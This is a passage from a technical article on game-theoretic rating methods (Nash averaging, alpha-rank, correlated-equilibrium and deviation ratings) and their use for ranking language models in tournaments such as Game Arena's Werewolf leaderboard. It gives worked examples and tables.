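In a hypothetical game, two managers each secretly pick an agent from the same pool. The agents play each other, and the manager whose agent wins gets a point. Managers may pick at random, with whatever probabilities they like. This is a two-player zero-sum game, and a mix of agents is an equilibrium strategy if no agent in the pool wins more than half its games against that mix on average.

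Suppose a pool has four agents, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all three beat D 60% of the time. If two players each choose an agent to enter, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to pick A, B and C with probability one third each. A player who always picked A would lose 70% of games to an opponent who picked C, and a player who picked D would lose 60% of games to an opponent who picked any of the other three.

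These probabilities become the weights in the rating:

rating of agent *i* = sum over every agent *j* of (weight of *j* × *i*'s win rate against *j*)

An agent's win rate against itself counts as 50%. A's rating is therefore the average of 50%, 70% and 30%, which is 50%. B and C also have ratings of 50%, and D has a rating of 40%.

Some tables have several equilibrium mixes. If two agents are exactly even with each other and beat everyone else, any division of the weight between them is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues pick the mix with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread:

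entropy = −(sum over every agent of weight × ln(weight))

Only one equilibrium mix can have the greatest entropy. If two different equilibrium mixes tied, a half-and-half blend of them would also be an equilibrium and would have more entropy than either.

(Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds in place of win rates. That gives the same weights here, but can give different ones when some links in a circle are stronger than others.)

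### Why copies make no difference

After a second copy of C joins, the two copies share C's weight.

| | Weight before | Rating before | Weight after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 50% | 1/3 | 50% |
| B | 1/3 | 50% | 1/3 | 50% |
| C (each copy) | 1/3 | 50% | 1/6 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 40% | 0 | 40% |

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating method clone-invariant if an added copy of an agent always gets the same rating as the original and no other rating changes.

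The proof for Nash averaging starts with an equilibrium mix from the old table and divides C's weight between the copies in any proportion. Every agent does exactly as well against the new mix as against the old one, because it gets the same results against either copy. No agent could beat the old mix, so none can beat the new one. Conversely, merging the copies' weights in any equilibrium of the new table gives an equilibrium of the old one. Copying an agent therefore changes the equilibria only by adding ways to divide its weight. Entropy is greatest when the copies share the weight equally.

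Weak agents are harmless for a similar reason. A newcomer that averages less than 50% against the current mix gets no weight, so the other ratings stay the same. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that an organiser can include every available agent without biasing the results.

The guarantee can fail when agents tie exactly. Suppose X and Y are evenly matched, X beats Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. The greatest-entropy mix is half X and half Y, which gives Z a rating of 25%. If a second copy of Y is added, the greatest-entropy mix gives a third to each of the three top agents. This puts two thirds of the weight on Y's style of play and lowers Z's rating to 20%. Liu, Gemp and colleagues describe the underlying weakness in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025): ordinary entropy treats copies as separate options. Exact ties are rare after thousands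 of games, but two equal agents will split a ten-game series 5–5 about a quarter of the time.

### Ties at the top, and one agent that decides everything

A, B and C all rate 50%, as must every agent with any weight in the equilibrium mix. No agent can average more than 50% against the mix, and an agent that averaged less would have no weight in it. In their earlier work on equilibrium ratings, Marris and colleagues defend such ties because any order among agents that beat each other in a circle would be misleading. That seems right for A, B and C, but a leaderboard that ties its best agents is of limited use to someone who has to choose one.

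If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every rating depends only on results against that agent. In the earlier example without a circle, P beat both Q and R 55% of the time, and Q beat R 95% of the time. Unlike Elo, Nash averaging correctly puts P first. But it rates both Q and R at 45%, because it ignores the games between them.

Game Arena's poker results would have the same problem. GPT-5.2 beat each of the nine other models, with win rates from 57% to 76%. Nash averaging would therefore rate those models only by their win rates against GPT-5.2, which ranged from 24% to 43%, and would use only nine of the 45 pairings. The Werewolf results contained no cycles, so one model must have beaten all the others there too, and only seven of the 28 pairings would count.

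Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks. One manager picks an agent to get the highest score, and the other picks a task to keep that score low. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied this version to AgentBench, a benchmark with results for 25 language models on eight tasks. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. The equilibrium gave web shopping 86.5% of the weight, a household task 13.5% and the other six tasks none, so GPT-4 tied for first with GPT-3.5-turbo.

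Clone-invariance doesn't protect the ratings from other changes to the pool. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing programs and 54 Atari video games. Four programs tied for first, and four games received all the weight. When they added a human and a program that pressed buttons at random, the human tied for first with three of the four previous leaders, and only one of the original four games kept any weight.

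The task version also needs scores on a common scale. Lanctot and colleagues note that with raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to a skiing game whose scores are large negative numbers. If each scenario in the MIT-led negotiation competition were a task, nearly all the weight would probably go to the chair scenario, simply because its scores are small.

### Small errors, large changes

A small error in the table can move the equilibrium a long way. Suppose C beats A 51% of the time in the four-agent pool, instead of 70%, and the other results stay the same. A small error could then reverse that one result, so that A beats C 51% of the time.

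| | Weight if C wins 51% | Rating | Weight if A wins 51% | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| C | 49% | 50% | 0% | 49% |
| D | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

If the edge in games between A and C shifts from C to A, B drops from a tie for first to last place, although none of its own results has changed. While C has the edge, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the three agents share the weight. Once A has the edge, it beats both of the others, so B's rating depends only on its games against A, which it usually loses. In a plain average, the same change would raise A's rating by less than one percentage point and leave B's unchanged. A and C would need to play each other about 9,600 times to reduce the margin of error on their win rate to one point.

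Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump in this way, and prove a weaker guarantee. If every entry in the table is nearly right, no agent can do much better than even against the mix calculated from it. For example, a manager who always picked A when C was slightly better would still win 49% of games against C. The mix is therefore a fairly reliable guide to which agent to enter, even when the ratings of the other agents are unreliable. An organiser who wants to publish the ratings should at least recalculate them on resampled games, as Game Arena did for Elo.

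### Why the method does not carry over to Diplomacy or bargaining

Nash averaging relies on two properties of two-player zero-sum games. Every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, and a computer can find an equilibrium quickly. Neither property holds in general when there are more than two players or when players can gain together.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two drivers choosing which side of the road to drive on. Each driver scores 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they crash. This game has three equilibria, and each gives different ratings.

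| Equilibrium | Rating of "keep left" | Rating of "keep right" |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep left | 1 | 0 |
| Both keep right | 0 | 1 |
| Each picks a side at random | ½ | ½ |

Neither rule is better in itself, so the ratings reflect a convention rather than skill. Choosing the equilibrium with the greatest entropy would give the third one, in which the drivers crash half the time and both do worse than under either convention.

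Adding copies of an agent can also change the ratings under that choice. If the pool contains five copies of "keep left" and one of "keep right", the equilibrium with the greatest entropy is the one where both drivers always keep left and pick evenly among the copies. Its entropy is 1.61 per driver, against 1.50 for picking a side at random. The extra copies therefore lower the rating of "keep right" from ½ to 0.

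Bargaining raises the same difficulty. In the earlier food game with two equilibria, an agent that insists on the $50–$30 deal would receive a rating of either $50 or $0, depending on which equilibrium the organiser chose.

Diplomacy has this problem even if one treats it as zero-sum. In a three-player version of its negotiations, France, Germany and Italy each name one ally. Two powers that name each other gain a point each, and the third loses two. Once any two have named each other, no player can gain by changing their choice alone, so each of the three possible alliances is an equilibrium. Italy scores −2 if France and Germany are allied and +1 in the other two cases, so its rating would depend on which alliance the organiser assumed.

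Finding an equilibrium is also hard, and Liu and colleagues note that even approximating one can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. The payoff table can also be far too large to fill. Lanctot and colleagues studied 31,049 human games from webDiplomacy with 52,958 players, for which the full table would need more than 10^32 entries. A table for ten language models would be far smaller, but an organiser would still have to fill it and then choose an equilibrium. Later methods use looser kinds of equilibrium or other rules for choosing one.

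### Where the method still makes sense

Nash averaging suits two-player zero-sum games such as chess and heads-up poker, if the organiser has enough games per pairing and can accept ties at the top. It also suits games between two teams if every player on a team is the same agent, as in Foaster's Werewolf tournament. The payoff table for that tournament would have a row for each Werewolf model, a column for each village model, and the Werewolves' win rate in each cell.

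The equilibrium would then contain two mixes, one of Werewolf models and one of village models. If the Werewolves won 45% of games between these mixes, every model in the Werewolf mix would get a rating of 45% and every model in the village mix 55%. As with separate Elo ratings for each role, part of that gap would reflect side advantage. Foaster's ten games per pair of models are probably too few for a method this sensitive to small errors. The ratings would also describe how well a model plays with copies of itself, which may not predict how well it plays with different models as teammates.

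An organiser could instead apply the method to head-to-head counts from mixed games, such as how often one model won a Werewolf game that another lost. But those counts already average over roles and teammates, so the equilibrium could not correct for either.

No published tournament in a hidden-role or negotiation game seems to have used Nash averaging to rate its agents, though researchers have used related calculations for other purposes. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) computes exact equilibria for several versions of *Avalon*, a game of secret good and evil teams, with up to six players. These equilibria describe how ideal players would choose their moves, whereas Nash averaging compares existing agents. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) comes closer to comparing agents by treating instructions to a negotiating model, such as to be calm or angry, as moves in a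 game about trading fruit or scheduling a meeting. It then computes an equilibrium over these instructions, but to find good ones rather than to rank agents. It uses a looser equilibrium than Nash's, which suits negotiations where both sides can gain.

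## Alpha-rank

An organiser who applies Nash averaging to Diplomacy or bargaining has to choose among several equilibria. Alpha-rank (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) avoids that choice by replacing the equilibrium with a model in which a population copies whichever agents do well. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it.

### From a mutant to a score

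Suppose 50 managers each enter an agent in a two-player game, and all of them use agent A. Occasionally, one manager tries a different agent, picked at random from the pool. This agent is called a mutant, a term from evolutionary biology. The managers compare results and copy one another, favouring the more successful agent, until they all use the mutant or have all gone back to A. Mutants are so rare that this always happens before the next one appears.

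The chance that the mutant takes over is:

chance of takeover = (1 − e^(−α × *d*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−α × *m* × *d*))

Here *d* is the mutant's average score against the current agent minus the current agent's average score against the mutant, *m* is the number of managers, and α sets how strongly the managers favour success. If *d* is zero, the chance is 1/*m*.

In the pool where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and all three beat D 60% of the time, a C mutant facing A has a *d* of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With 50 managers and an α of 1, the mutant takes over the population 33% of the time. An A mutant facing C does so about once in a billion attempts.

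The population therefore moves at random from one agent to another, forming a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. From A, the chance of moving to C in one step is 1/3 (the chance that the mutant is C) times 33%, or 11%. In the long run, the population spends a fixed share of its time at each agent, wherever it started, and those shares are the agents' scores.

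| α | C takes over from A | A takes over from C | Score of A, B and C (each) | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.6% | 29.6% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 33% | about 0% | 33.3% | about 0% |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

When α is zero, the managers copy at random and every agent gets the same score. When α is very large, a mutant that outscores the current agent always takes over, and one that scores less never does. The population then cycles from A to C to B and back to A, spending an average of three steps at each, and never returns to D.

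### What a large α ignores

When α is very large, the scores depend only on which strategy wins each matchup, not by how much. *α-Rank* includes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. The Nash equilibrium is to play rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16, but Omidshafiei and colleagues get a score of one third for each move.

Ignoring margins can give a strong agent a score of zero. In an example from *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021), two good agents win every game against two bad ones, and the better of the two beats the other 55% of the time. The best agent scores 100% and the rest score zero, so the second-best agent ties with the two bad ones. In the Werewolf results from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the model that beat all the others would also score 100%, and the other seven would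 tie at zero.

A large α also makes the scores jump when a close result reverses, as they do in Nash averaging. For example, if C beats A only 51% of the time in the four-agent pool, a small error that reverses this result makes the scores jump, although D's stays practically zero.

| α | Scores of A, B and C if C wins 51% | Scores of A, B and C if A wins 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84%, 8%, 8% | 94%, 3%, 3% |
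| 10 | 73%, 13%, 13% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Very large | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

With an α of 1, A leads either way and its score rises by only ten points. A moderate α therefore seems safer for noisy tournaments, but the organiser has to choose another number. The right value also depends on the scoring scale, because the formula multiplies α by the difference in scores. Recording a negotiation in cents instead of dollars has the same effect as multiplying α by 100.

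### Copies change the scores

Alpha-rank is not clone-invariant. If someone enters a second copy of C, the scores for a very large α become:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 20% |
| B | 33.3% | 40% |
| C (each copy) | 33.3% | 20% |
| D | 0% | 0% |

Each step now has four possible mutants. When the population uses A, either copy of C can take over, so A lasts two steps on average. When it uses B, only A can take over, so B lasts four steps on average. The two copies of C together also last four steps on average, because only B beats them and switching between copies leaves the population playing C. A full cycle therefore takes ten steps on average.

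With six copies of C, A's score would fall to 7.7% and B's would rise to 46.2%. But when α is very large, adding copies can't raise a score from zero or reduce a positive score to zero, so D stays below A however many copies of C join. In a plain average, six copies were enough to put D ahead of A.

### A separate population for each seat

Diplomacy has seven unequal seats, so the many-population version of alpha-rank gives each seat its own population. The managers who play France copy only other managers who play France. The state of the process is now an assignment of an agent to each of the seven powers, such as A as France, B as Germany and so on.

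At each step, a mutant appears in one population while the other six stay the same. The takeover formula is the same, but *d* now compares the seat's score under the mutant with its score under the current agent, against the same six opponents. With eight agents, each seating has 7 × 7 = 49 possible one-seat changes, all equally likely to be tried. An agent's score as France is the share of time the process spends at seatings where that agent plays France. Since the method compares agents playing France only with one another, France's strong starting position can't inflate their scores.

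Alpha-rank doesn't require two players or a fixed total payoff, so it works for Diplomacy, bargaining and cooperative games. It also gives a single answer once the organiser has fixed the settings. Arrows connect seatings that differ in one seat and point to the seating where the agent in the changed seat scores higher, so they show any cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The final scores alone don't show this, because three agents in such a cycle can get a third each, just as three evenly matched agents would.

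The settings can matter a great deal in bargaining. In the earlier food game with two equilibria, one agent insists on the $40–$40 deal and another on the $50–$30 deal, and mismatched demands leave both players with nothing. If α is large but finite, the process spends nearly all its time at $40–$40. A player who gets $30 has less to lose by abandoning the deal than one who gets $40, so the process leaves the $50–$30 deal more easily.

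Rashid and colleagues mention another common way to run the calculation, which treats α as infinite and gives every losing mutant a tiny chance of success. If that chance is the same for all of them, the sizes of the losses no longer matter, and each deal gets half the time. Two organisers could therefore both report "large-α" scores for the same table and disagree about which negotiator is better.

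Copies can also change the scores in the many-population version. For two drivers who must keep to the same side of the road, "keep left" and "keep right" each score 50%. If each driver can choose from five copies of "keep left" and one of "keep right", there are 25 pairings in which both keep left and only one in which both keep right. Alpha-rank gives each of these 26 pairings an equal share of the time, so the score of "keep right" falls to 1/26, or about 4%.

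### What the score measures

Marris and colleagues call alpha-rank a mass rating because an agent's score is its share of probability. In a payoff rating, such as Nash averaging, the score is what the agent would earn. An alpha-rank score of 40% therefore means that a population of imitators would use the agent 40% of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent wins 40% of its games or is twice as good as one with a score of 20%.

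Suppose a cooperative negotiator shares its priorities honestly, while a defecting one lies about them.

| Pairing | First negotiator gets | Second negotiator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and cooperator | $40 | $40 |
| Defector and cooperator | $50 | $10 |
| Defector and defector | $20 | $20 |

In a population of cooperators, a defecting mutant gets $50 from a deal that leaves its counterpart with $10, so defection takes over. A lone cooperator can't take over a population of defectors. With a very large α, the defector scores 100% and the cooperator zero. The many-population version gives the same result, because either player gains $10 by switching to defection, whatever the other does.

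This is a reasonable prediction of what imitators would do, but it is badly wrong as a guide to which negotiator a company should want everyone to use, because each player's earnings fall from $40 to $20 when the defector takes over. Other methods have the same weakness, since mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, and the defector averages $35 against an equal mix of opponents while the cooperator averages $25.

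The one-population version has a more serious fault of its own in general-sum games. Suppose two cooperative negotiators get $40 each, two obstructive negotiators get $5 each, and when the two types meet, the obstructor gets $35 and the cooperator gets $10. The cooperator earns more against either opponent, $40 instead of $35 against a cooperator and $10 instead of $5 against an obstructor. But the one-population rule that Rashid and colleagues give compares the two sides of a single match, so the obstructor takes over and scores 100% because $35 is more than $10.

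The many-population version compares $35 with the $40 a cooperator would have earned in the same seat, so it gives the cooperator 100%. This fits a basic requirement that Marris and colleagues list for ratings: an agent that does at least as well as another in every situation should never rate below it. Anyone using alpha-rank for bargaining should therefore give each seat its own population, even if the two seats are identical. Otherwise the calculation rewards an agent for getting more than its counterpart, much like scoring each negotiation as a win for the higher earner.

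### The size of the table

The many-population version needs an average result for every seating the process might visit, including those where the same agent holds several seats. With eight agents, seven-player Diplomacy has 8^7 = 2,097,152 seatings. Eight-player Werewolf has fewer distinct seatings because players with the same role are interchangeable. There are 36 possible pairs of Werewolves, 8 choices of Seer, 8 of Doctor and 330 possible groups of four Villagers, for a total of 36 × 8 × 8 × 330 = 760,320.

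Even if no combination had occurred twice, Game Arena's 31,472 Werewolf games would cover only about 4% of that table. Each entry would also need more than one game. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei et al., 2019) reports that experiments with simulated soccer and three-player Kuhn poker needed on the order of 1,000 games per entry for reasonably accurate scores.

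| Table for eight agents | Entries | Games at 1,000 per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, every seating | 2,097,152 | 2.1 billion |
| Werewolf, every assignment of roles | 760,320 | 760 million |
| Diplomacy, ignoring who plays which power | 3,432 | 3.4 million |
| Werewolf, one agent playing all the Werewolves and one the whole village | 64 | 64,000 |

The smaller tables leave out information. The table in the third row records which agents took part but averages over their powers, so it can't show that an agent is strong as France and weak as Austria. A well-funded tournament could fill in the table in the last row, but that table describes only agents that work with copies of themselves. OpenSpiel's *α-Rank*, a public implementation of the method, accepts both full and compressed tables.

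Researchers also disagree about how hard the calculation is. Omidshafiei and colleagues claimed that computing time grows only polynomially with the number of seatings. Yang and colleagues (2019), in *α^α-Rank*, object that the number of seatings itself grows exponentially with the number of players. They conjecture that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is likely to exist for large cases. Their method avoids storing the whole Markov chain, but Rashid and colleagues point out that it assumes anyone can look up a table entry easily and without noise. α^α-Rank therefore helps little with language-model tournaments, where playing the games is likely to cost far more than computing the scores.

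### Choosing which games to play

Rowland and colleagues also work out how many games per entry would guarantee the right scores for a very large α:

games per entry > 8 × *M*² × ln(2 × entries × players ÷ error chance) ÷ gap²

*M* is the largest possible absolute score, and the gap is the smallest change in a seat's score that swapping its agent can produce. For Diplomacy with eight agents, shifting the score shares to run from −½ to ½ makes *M* equal to ½. If every swap changed the seat's score by at least 5 percentage points, a 95% guarantee would take about 16,000 games per seating, or 34 billion in total. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer games might be enough in practice. But real gaps are often smaller than 5 points, and halving the gap quadruples the bound.

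An organiser needs fewer games if they are concentrated where the results are still uncertain. Rowland and colleagues' algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, starts with every comparison between two agents in the same seat and plays games for each one until the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. The soccer experiment had ten agents and 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the algorithm used their whole budget of 100,000 games.

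The algorithm also can't finish if two agents are exactly equal, because their intervals never permanently separate. A tournament with two copies of the same model would have this problem, so the organiser would have to remove one copy or limit the number of games.

When results remain uncertain, Rowland and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest score each agent could have within the table's margins of error. These bounds are a useful check when α is large. If C beats A in 51% of their games, give or take two points, A's true score could be as low as a third or as high as 100%.

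Rashid and colleagues choose games more selectively. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the whole payoff table, uses it to predict the possible results of each match, and plays the match expected to reduce uncertainty about the final scores the most. In the example with two good and two bad agents, it mostly plays the good ones against each other. ResponseGraphUCB plays many games to separate the two bad agents, although their order doesn't affect the scores. The advantage was clearer with three good agents and five bad ones, and it grew when the researchers built in known facts, such as that two agents' win rates against each other add to 100%.

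Choosing each match this way takes a lot of computing, because the method calculates alpha-rank 80,000 times for a four-by-four table of agents. That is reasonable if a game involves thousands of calls to a language model, but Rashid and colleagues tested the method only on small artificial two-player games. The method also concentrates on the few agents that could score above zero. This suits a developer looking for the best agent, but it would provide little information about the rest for a public leaderboard.

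Another option is to estimate missing entries from patterns in the known ones, as film sites predict a viewer's rating of an unseen film. Rowland and colleagues tried this only in a preliminary analysis of two-player games with a winner and a loser. A table for a seven-player game would be much harder to complete, because an entry can depend on a particular combination of opponents.

### Where researchers have used it

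Omidshafiei and colleagues applied alpha-rank to agents for Go, chess, simulated soccer and poker. More recently, *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) applied it to agents that cooperate to colour a network, a task in which linked points normally need different colours. Koliou and Vouros trained agents with several styles of play, simulated every combination of styles, and used alpha-rank to find the combinations that would persist.

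These studies ranked combinations of agents instead of single agents, which may be a better way to use alpha-rank for negotiation too. A company choosing a negotiator to deal with strangers needs to know which pairings reach good agreements and whether either side would want to switch agents, and the many-population version shows both. But the studies didn't test negotiation or hidden roles, and the agents in the colouring task had no reason to deceive one another.

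## Equilibrium ratings for many players, and the Werewolf leaderboard that uses one

Nash averaging fails outside two-player zero-sum games because other games can have several equilibria, each with its own ratings. One remedy is to use a looser kind of equilibrium that makes it easier to arrive at a single set of ratings. Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard uses this kind of equilibrium.

### Equilibria with a mediator

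In the earlier food game, player A wants the crepes, player B wants the apples, and both would like the bananas. Suppose each must either insist on all the bananas or yield. If both yield, they split the bananas, and if both insist, there is no deal.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | $0, $0 | $50, $30 |
| A yields | $30, $50 | $40, $40 |

Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and privately tells one player to insist and the other to yield. If A hears "insist", A knows B will yield, so insisting earns $50 instead of $40. If A hears "yield", yielding earns $30 and insisting earns nothing. The same is true for B, so neither gains by disobeying. A plan with this property is a correlated equilibrium. Under this one, the players always reach a deal and average $40 each. In the only Nash equilibrium that treats them alike, each insists a quarter of the time, and they average $37.50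 because they sometimes both insist.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is looser still. Each player has to decide before hearing the instruction, and can only choose between obeying it, whatever it is, and committing to one fixed move. The test uses the following quantity:

gain from committing to a move = average payoff from always making that move while the others follow the plan − average payoff when everyone follows the plan

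The plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no move gives any player a gain above zero. Under the coin toss, a player averages $40 by following the plan, $35 by always yielding and $25 by always insisting, so the gains from always yielding and always insisting are −$5 and −$15.

Every correlated equilibrium passes this test, but so do some other plans. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a mediator tells both players to make the same move, chosen at random. A player who commits to rock averages zero, the same as it would by obeying, so the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will also play rock, and can win by switching to paper.

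For ratings, each player is a manager who picks an agent, and the mediator's plan gives a probability to every combination of agents. A blend of two coarse correlated equilibria is always another coarse correlated equilibrium, which is not always true of Nash equilibria. A rule such as "take the equilibrium with the greatest entropy" therefore picks exactly one plan, however many players there are and whether or not they can gain together. The same is true of correlated equilibria.

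### Payoff ratings

In 2022, Marris and colleagues proposed rating an agent by what it earns when the mediator picks it:

payoff rating of an agent = its average payoff over the combinations in which the plan assigns that agent to the player

Under the coin toss, "insist" rates $50 and "yield" rates $30. A plain average over the opponent's two moves reverses the order, with $25 for "insist" and $35 for "yield", because it assumes the opponent insists half the time whatever the player does.

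The rating is undefined for an agent that the mediator never picks. To avoid this, Marris and colleagues first find the strictest plan, which is the one that minimizes the largest gain from committing. In the food game, that plan is the coin toss. They then loosen the requirement very slightly and choose the plan with the greatest entropy, which gives every combination a probability above zero.

Marris and colleagues tried the method on the 2018–19 season of the English Premier League. Liverpool beat every club except Manchester City, but City only came out even against Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle. Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea. The method gave the clubs in this weak circle equal ratings, which put mid-table Leicester and Crystal Palace level with Manchester City. Marris and colleagues consider such grouping a virtue,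 but it is fragile here because two clubs meet only twice a season and one different result could break the circle.

### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris et al., 2025) uses the gain from committing as the rating. In the food game, "yield" therefore rates −$5 and "insist" rates −$15. This reverses the order given by the payoff ratings, although both use the same coin toss. The payoff rating measures how well a move does when the mediator coordinates it with the opponent's, while the deviation rating measures how much a player would lose by always making that move. A company that wants one negotiator for every deal is probably closer to the player who always makes the same move.

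The method chooses a plan in stages:

1. Find the plans that make the largest gain, across all players and agents, as small as possible.
2. Fix the gains that cannot go any lower, and record them as ratings.
3. Among the plans that remain, make the largest of the other gains as small as possible, and repeat until every agent has a rating.

Each stage is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly, and the number of stages is at most the total number of agents across all the players. Several plans may remain after the last stage, but they all produce the same gains, so the ratings are unique.

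Clone-invariance follows from the same design. A copy of an agent earns what the original earns against any opponents, so committing to either gives the same gain. The mediator can divide the original's probability between the two, but no division produces a set of gains that was impossible before, so the staged search ends at the same ratings.

Choosing the equilibrium with the greatest entropy does not give this guarantee. An example is the game in which the two drivers score 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they crash.

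| | Gain from always keeping left | Gain from always keeping right |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest entropy, one version of each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Greatest entropy, five copies of "keep left" per driver | 0 | −0.65 |
| Deviation ratings, with or without the copies | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one version of each rule, the plan with the greatest entropy makes all four combinations equally likely, so the drivers crash half the time and neither rule is better. Extra copies of "keep left" shift the plan towards keeping left, and "keep right" starts to look like a mistake. The strictest plan is a coin toss between both drivers keeping left and both keeping right, and extra copies don't change it.

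In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings match Nash averaging apart from a constant. In the pool where A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat D, A, B and C rate zero and D rates −10 percentage points. Like Nash averaging, deviation ratings don't give credit for cooperation. In the alpha-rank example, the lying negotiator rates zero and the honest one −$10, because lying earns more whatever the other side does.

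Marris and colleagues also simulated training that used ratings to select strategies. They started with eight random strategies per player and in each round replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Selection by plain averages and by deviation ratings both brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game. Average payoffs fell by similar amounts under both methods, so deviation ratings helped to find stable strategies but not more profitable ones.

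### A player who picks the test

Games with three or more players also allow the organiser to treat the choice of test as a player. In the Premier League study, a third player chose whether to back the home club or the away club. *Deviation Ratings* does something similar with LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks for language models. Two players each pick a model and a third picks a task:

payoff of model player A = score of A's model on the task − score of B's model on the task

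payoff of model player B = the same number with its sign reversed

payoff of the task player = the size of the difference, ignoring its sign

The task player therefore chooses tasks that separate the two models, whereas the task version of Nash averaging tends to put the weight on the hardest tasks, even if every model fails them.

On LiveBench data from August 2024, the equilibrium rating put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o in a tie for first. Each had a speciality, such as generating code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elo ratings were nearly identical to plain averages, and neither method produced this tie.

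Liu and colleagues built a similar game for open-ended chat. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and a third player picks a prompt. The king earns between −1 and +1 depending on whose answer a judge prefers, the rebel earns the opposite, and the prompt player earns the size of the difference. But if the rebel picks the same model as the king, the rebel gets −1. Without this penalty, both might always pick the strongest model, and the prompt player would have no two models to tell apart. The leaderboard uses each model's rating for the king, which is what the king would gain by always picking that model.

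Liu and colleagues still select an equilibrium by entropy, but they use their own version, affinity entropy. It measures how similar two options are by comparing their payoffs against every choice the other players could make, and it treats identical options as one. If a player has option X and nine copies of option Y, ordinary entropy is greatest when X gets a tenth of the probability, while affinity entropy is greatest when X gets half.

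Liu and colleagues tested this with 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 extra prompts, its Elo rank had fallen a long way, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even with 500. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the extra prompts changed the rankings. The test is good evidence that their ratings resist copies. It is weaker evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro deserved first place, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, a problem they warn about.

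### Game Arena's version for Werewolf

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapted this game for Werewolf, with roles in place of prompts. They start with one number for each model in each role:

*v*(model, role) = games the model won in that role ÷ games it played in that role

One player picks a role (Werewolf, Seer, Doctor or Villager) and two players, A and B, each pick a model:

payoff of A = *v*(A's model, role) − *v*(B's model, role)

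payoff of B = −(payoff of A)

payoff of the role player = the size of A's payoff, ignoring its sign

The Werewolf leaderboard uses the correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy. Its developers argue that a Nash equilibrium might put all the weight on the most revealing role, which would make the ratings too sensitive to chance results in that role. A model's rating is its average payoff against opposing models and roles drawn from the equilibrium. To get 95% intervals, the developers resampled the games as they did for Elo and recalculated everything from win rates to equilibrium each time. The public code library *polarix* computes ratings of this kind.

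| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% |

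Zero means breaking even against the equilibrium's opponents. Most ratings are negative because those opponents are strong.

Google's subsidiary Kaggle hosts Game Arena, which Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced as a public benchmark, and Google's models hold the top two places. That isn't evidence of favouritism, and anyone can recompute the ratings from the public game records. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, shows a Werewolf leaderboard dated 22 January 2026 with the same two models on top. The technical report came out in September 2026 but covers models from early that year, so it can't show how later models compare.

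### Roles and substitutes

A model's rating is the sum of contributions from each role. Each contribution depends on how far the model leads or trails in that role and how much weight the equilibrium gives the role. The Seer role lowered the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues interpret as difficulty sharing private information without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also describe Gemini 3 Flash Preview's contributions as positive for both sides, which is hard to reconcile with its negative total.

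A separate measure, the substitution index, estimates what happens when one model replaces another on a team. A team here is the set of models that play one role in a game, such as the four Villagers, and its value is its win rate across all its games.

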